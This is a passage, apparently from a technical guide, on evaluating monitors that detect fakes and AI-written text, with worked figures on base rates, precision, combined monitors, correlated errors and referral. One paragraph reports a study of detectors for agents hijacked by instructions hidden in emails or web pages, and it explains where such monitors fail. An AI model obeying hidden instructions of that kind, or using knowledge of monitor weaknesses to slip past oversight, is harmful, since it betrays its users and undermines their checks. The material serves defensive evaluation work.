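| Well above chance | Near chance | The model does not use the signal | Fine-tuning, or the baseline itself as the detector |
| Well above chance | Well below chance | The model misreads the signal | Labelled examples |
| Well above chance | Well above chance | The model can use the signal | Harder and newer material |

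The test should include material from sources newer than the training data. Yu and colleagues trained a detector, PE-518, that averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight earlier collections and 60.6% on theirs. Its AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.566, so changing the threshold would not have restored its accuracy. For a general model, the items themselves must have appeared after its training data ended, because that data may otherwise include an article about the fake. The test should also include new genuine items, because unfamiliar recordings and photographs also cause false alarms.

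The number of genuine items in a test limits how low a false-alarm rate testers can claim. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n genuine items, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If it raises none on 300 genuine photographs, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### When the target is rare

Most test collections contain about as many fakes as genuine items, but a monitor in use may see one fake in a hundred. The share of its alarms that are true, its precision, depends on this proportion. If π is the share of items that are positive, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

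precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

If 100 of 10,000 items (1%) are positive, a general model that catches 60% of the positives and flags 5% of the rest raises 60 true alarms and 495 false ones, so 11% of its alarms are true. A specialised detector that catches 90% of the positives and flags 2% of the rest raises 90 true alarms and 198 false ones, so 31% of its alarms are true. If half of the items were positive, 92% of the general model's alarms would be true. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example in which a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate correctly flags 95 AI-written essays and wrongly flags 495 human-written ones.

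These rates are invented, and the specialist doesn't always do better. At the rates Yu and colleagues measured, Gemini 3.8 Flash would catch 60 of the 100 fakes with about 155 false alarms, and the specialist, B-Free, would catch 36 with about 310.

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or a web page. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that look for such attacks in records of agents' sessions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items in the eleven detector evaluations they reviewed. They calculated that if only 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. Changing only the mix of easy and hard harmless sessions moved its precision between 3.9% and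 11.7%, so testers need harmless examples like those the detector will encounter in use.

In the same study, a general model did much better on unfamiliar material. Detectors trained on one collection of agent records had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on another, which is about chance. AlignmentCheck, a set of instructions for a general model to check whether each action serves a goal the user did not set, reached 0.930 with no training on either collection. Even so, fewer than 10% of its alarms would be true if 2% of sessions contained an attack. It flags a whole session if any action looks suspicious, so a long session has many chances to cause a false alarm.

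### Combining two monitors

An operator who has both a general model and a detector can raise an alarm when either fires or only when both do. If their errors are independent, alarming when either fires misses only the positives that both miss, so it catches 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 96% of positives. It also raises false alarms on 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9% of the other items. Requiring both to fire catches 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of positives and raises false alarms on 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of the other items.

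Under referral, the detector decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the general model. Suppose the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for positives and one for negatives. A strict threshold that 0.25% of negatives exceed would catch 70% of positives, and a loose one that 5% of negatives exceed would catch 95%. The detector flags items above the strict threshold, clears those below the loose one, and leaves the 496 in between to the general model.

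| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Items the general model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 60 | 495 | 11% | 10,000 |
| Detector alone | 90 | 198 | 31% | 0 |
| Alarm if either fires | 96 | 683 | 12% | 9,712 |
| Alarm only if both fire | 54 | 10 | 84% | 288 |
| Detector refers doubtful items | 85 | 48 | 64% | 496 |

The either-or rule finds 6 more positives than the detector alone but raises 485 more false alarms, about 81 for each extra positive. That may be worthwhile if a missed positive could lead to deaths and people can review several hundred alarms. Requiring both to flag a case suits a system that acts on alarms automatically, such as one that suspends accounts, if missing nearly half of the positives is acceptable.

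But an operator should first check whether moving the detector's threshold would work as well. With the same bell curves, the detector alone could catch 96 positives with about 560 false alarms, or 54 with about 6. Both results are better than those of the simple combinations, because those rules ignore how high the detector's score was. Referral uses the score, and it catches 85 positives with 48 false alarms, while the detector alone would raise about 110 to catch as many. Real scores seldom follow bell curves closely, so this comparison needs test data.

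Using a general model alone is sensible when no suitable detector exists, when there are too few labelled examples to train one, or when the evidence lies in the content.

### Why the errors overlap

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a general model is less likely to catch a fake that specialised detectors missed than other fakes. The figures for combined monitors were calculated as if both were equally likely. If the study's ten specialised detectors had made independent errors, all ten would have missed about 23 of the 600 fakes, but they missed 94. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of those 94, or 48%, compared with 60% of all the fakes, and Kimi K3 caught 34%, compared with 57%.

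Some items are hard for every system, such as a photograph in which an editor has removed two parked cars. Heavy compression can destroy evidence that several systems need. Detectors may also share an encoder, training pictures or a processing step. Singh and colleagues combined five detection scores, three of them from versions of one detector, AIDE. On a single-pixel image, all three AIDE versions and one other detector returned no score. The remaining detector classified the image as real, yet the combined system gave a 99.85% probability that it was AI-generated, because nobody had trained the system to handle missing scores.

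Panels of language models have the same weakness. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced less than one. Variety doesn't necessarily solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that using different model families or styles of prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

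It is therefore worth measuring how much monitors' errors overlap before choosing which to use. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written text on the web using a trained classifier, Open Pangram, and Binoculars, which relies on how predictable a text is to language models. They did not count the commercial Pangram 4 as another independent reading because its errors were too closely correlated with Open Pangram's.

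Overlapping errors do the most damage when both monitors must flag an image to raise an alarm. In the example, the detector raises 198 false alarms, and an independent general model would confirm 5% of them, or 10. If both monitors tend to flag heavily retouched photographs, the general model might confirm 30%, or 59. Precision would then fall from 84% to 48%, even with each monitor's error rates unchanged.

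The either-or rule has a different problem, which is that it raises more false alarms. Yu and colleagues paired each specialised detector with each general model and counted an image as fake if either one flagged it. Compared with the general model alone, the typical pair caught 9.4 percentage points more fakes but also wrongly flagged 9.0 points more real photographs. In a stream with 1% fakes, that means about 9 more fakes caught and 890 more false alarms per 10,000 images. AlignGemini's either-or rule did well on collections where fakes were common, which hides much of the increase in false alarms.

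### Does referral work in practice?

Referral often saves money but improves accuracy less reliably. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which a cheap probe on a model's activations screened conversations for misuse and passed suspicious ones to a language model. The combination kept most of the language model's performance for little more than the cost of the probe.

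*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested referral on errors in AI-written text. The system used the strongest of several inexpensive judges and brought in the others only when that judge was uncertain. On three types of error, it beat voting, and it beat GPT-6 Sol by 0.6 to 2.6 points of balanced accuracy at 1% to 3% of the cost. On two other types, it trailed GPT-6 Sol by 3.9 and 7.1 points. The best referral rate differed between types, so an operator would have to tune it for each.

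*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested small models that referred uncertain items to a larger Qwen model. Most combinations were no more accurate than the better of the two models alone. In one case, the small model scored 59.7% and the larger one 72.5%. The combination reached 72.4%, but only by referring 95% of the items, which barely reduced use of the larger model.

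Referral also can't recover a positive that the first monitor confidently clears. A detector that relies on fine pixel detail may give a compressed fake a very low score, so the general model never receives it, even if the picture contains an obvious mistake. Where files often arrive damaged, the general model should check them whatever the detector's score.

Random checks of cleared items are a poor way to find such misses when positives are rare. In the referral example, about 5 positives remain among some 9,400 cleared items, and a random check of 500 would most likely find none. Operators can learn more by regularly adding known fakes to the incoming items, including some from new generators, and counting how many are cleared.
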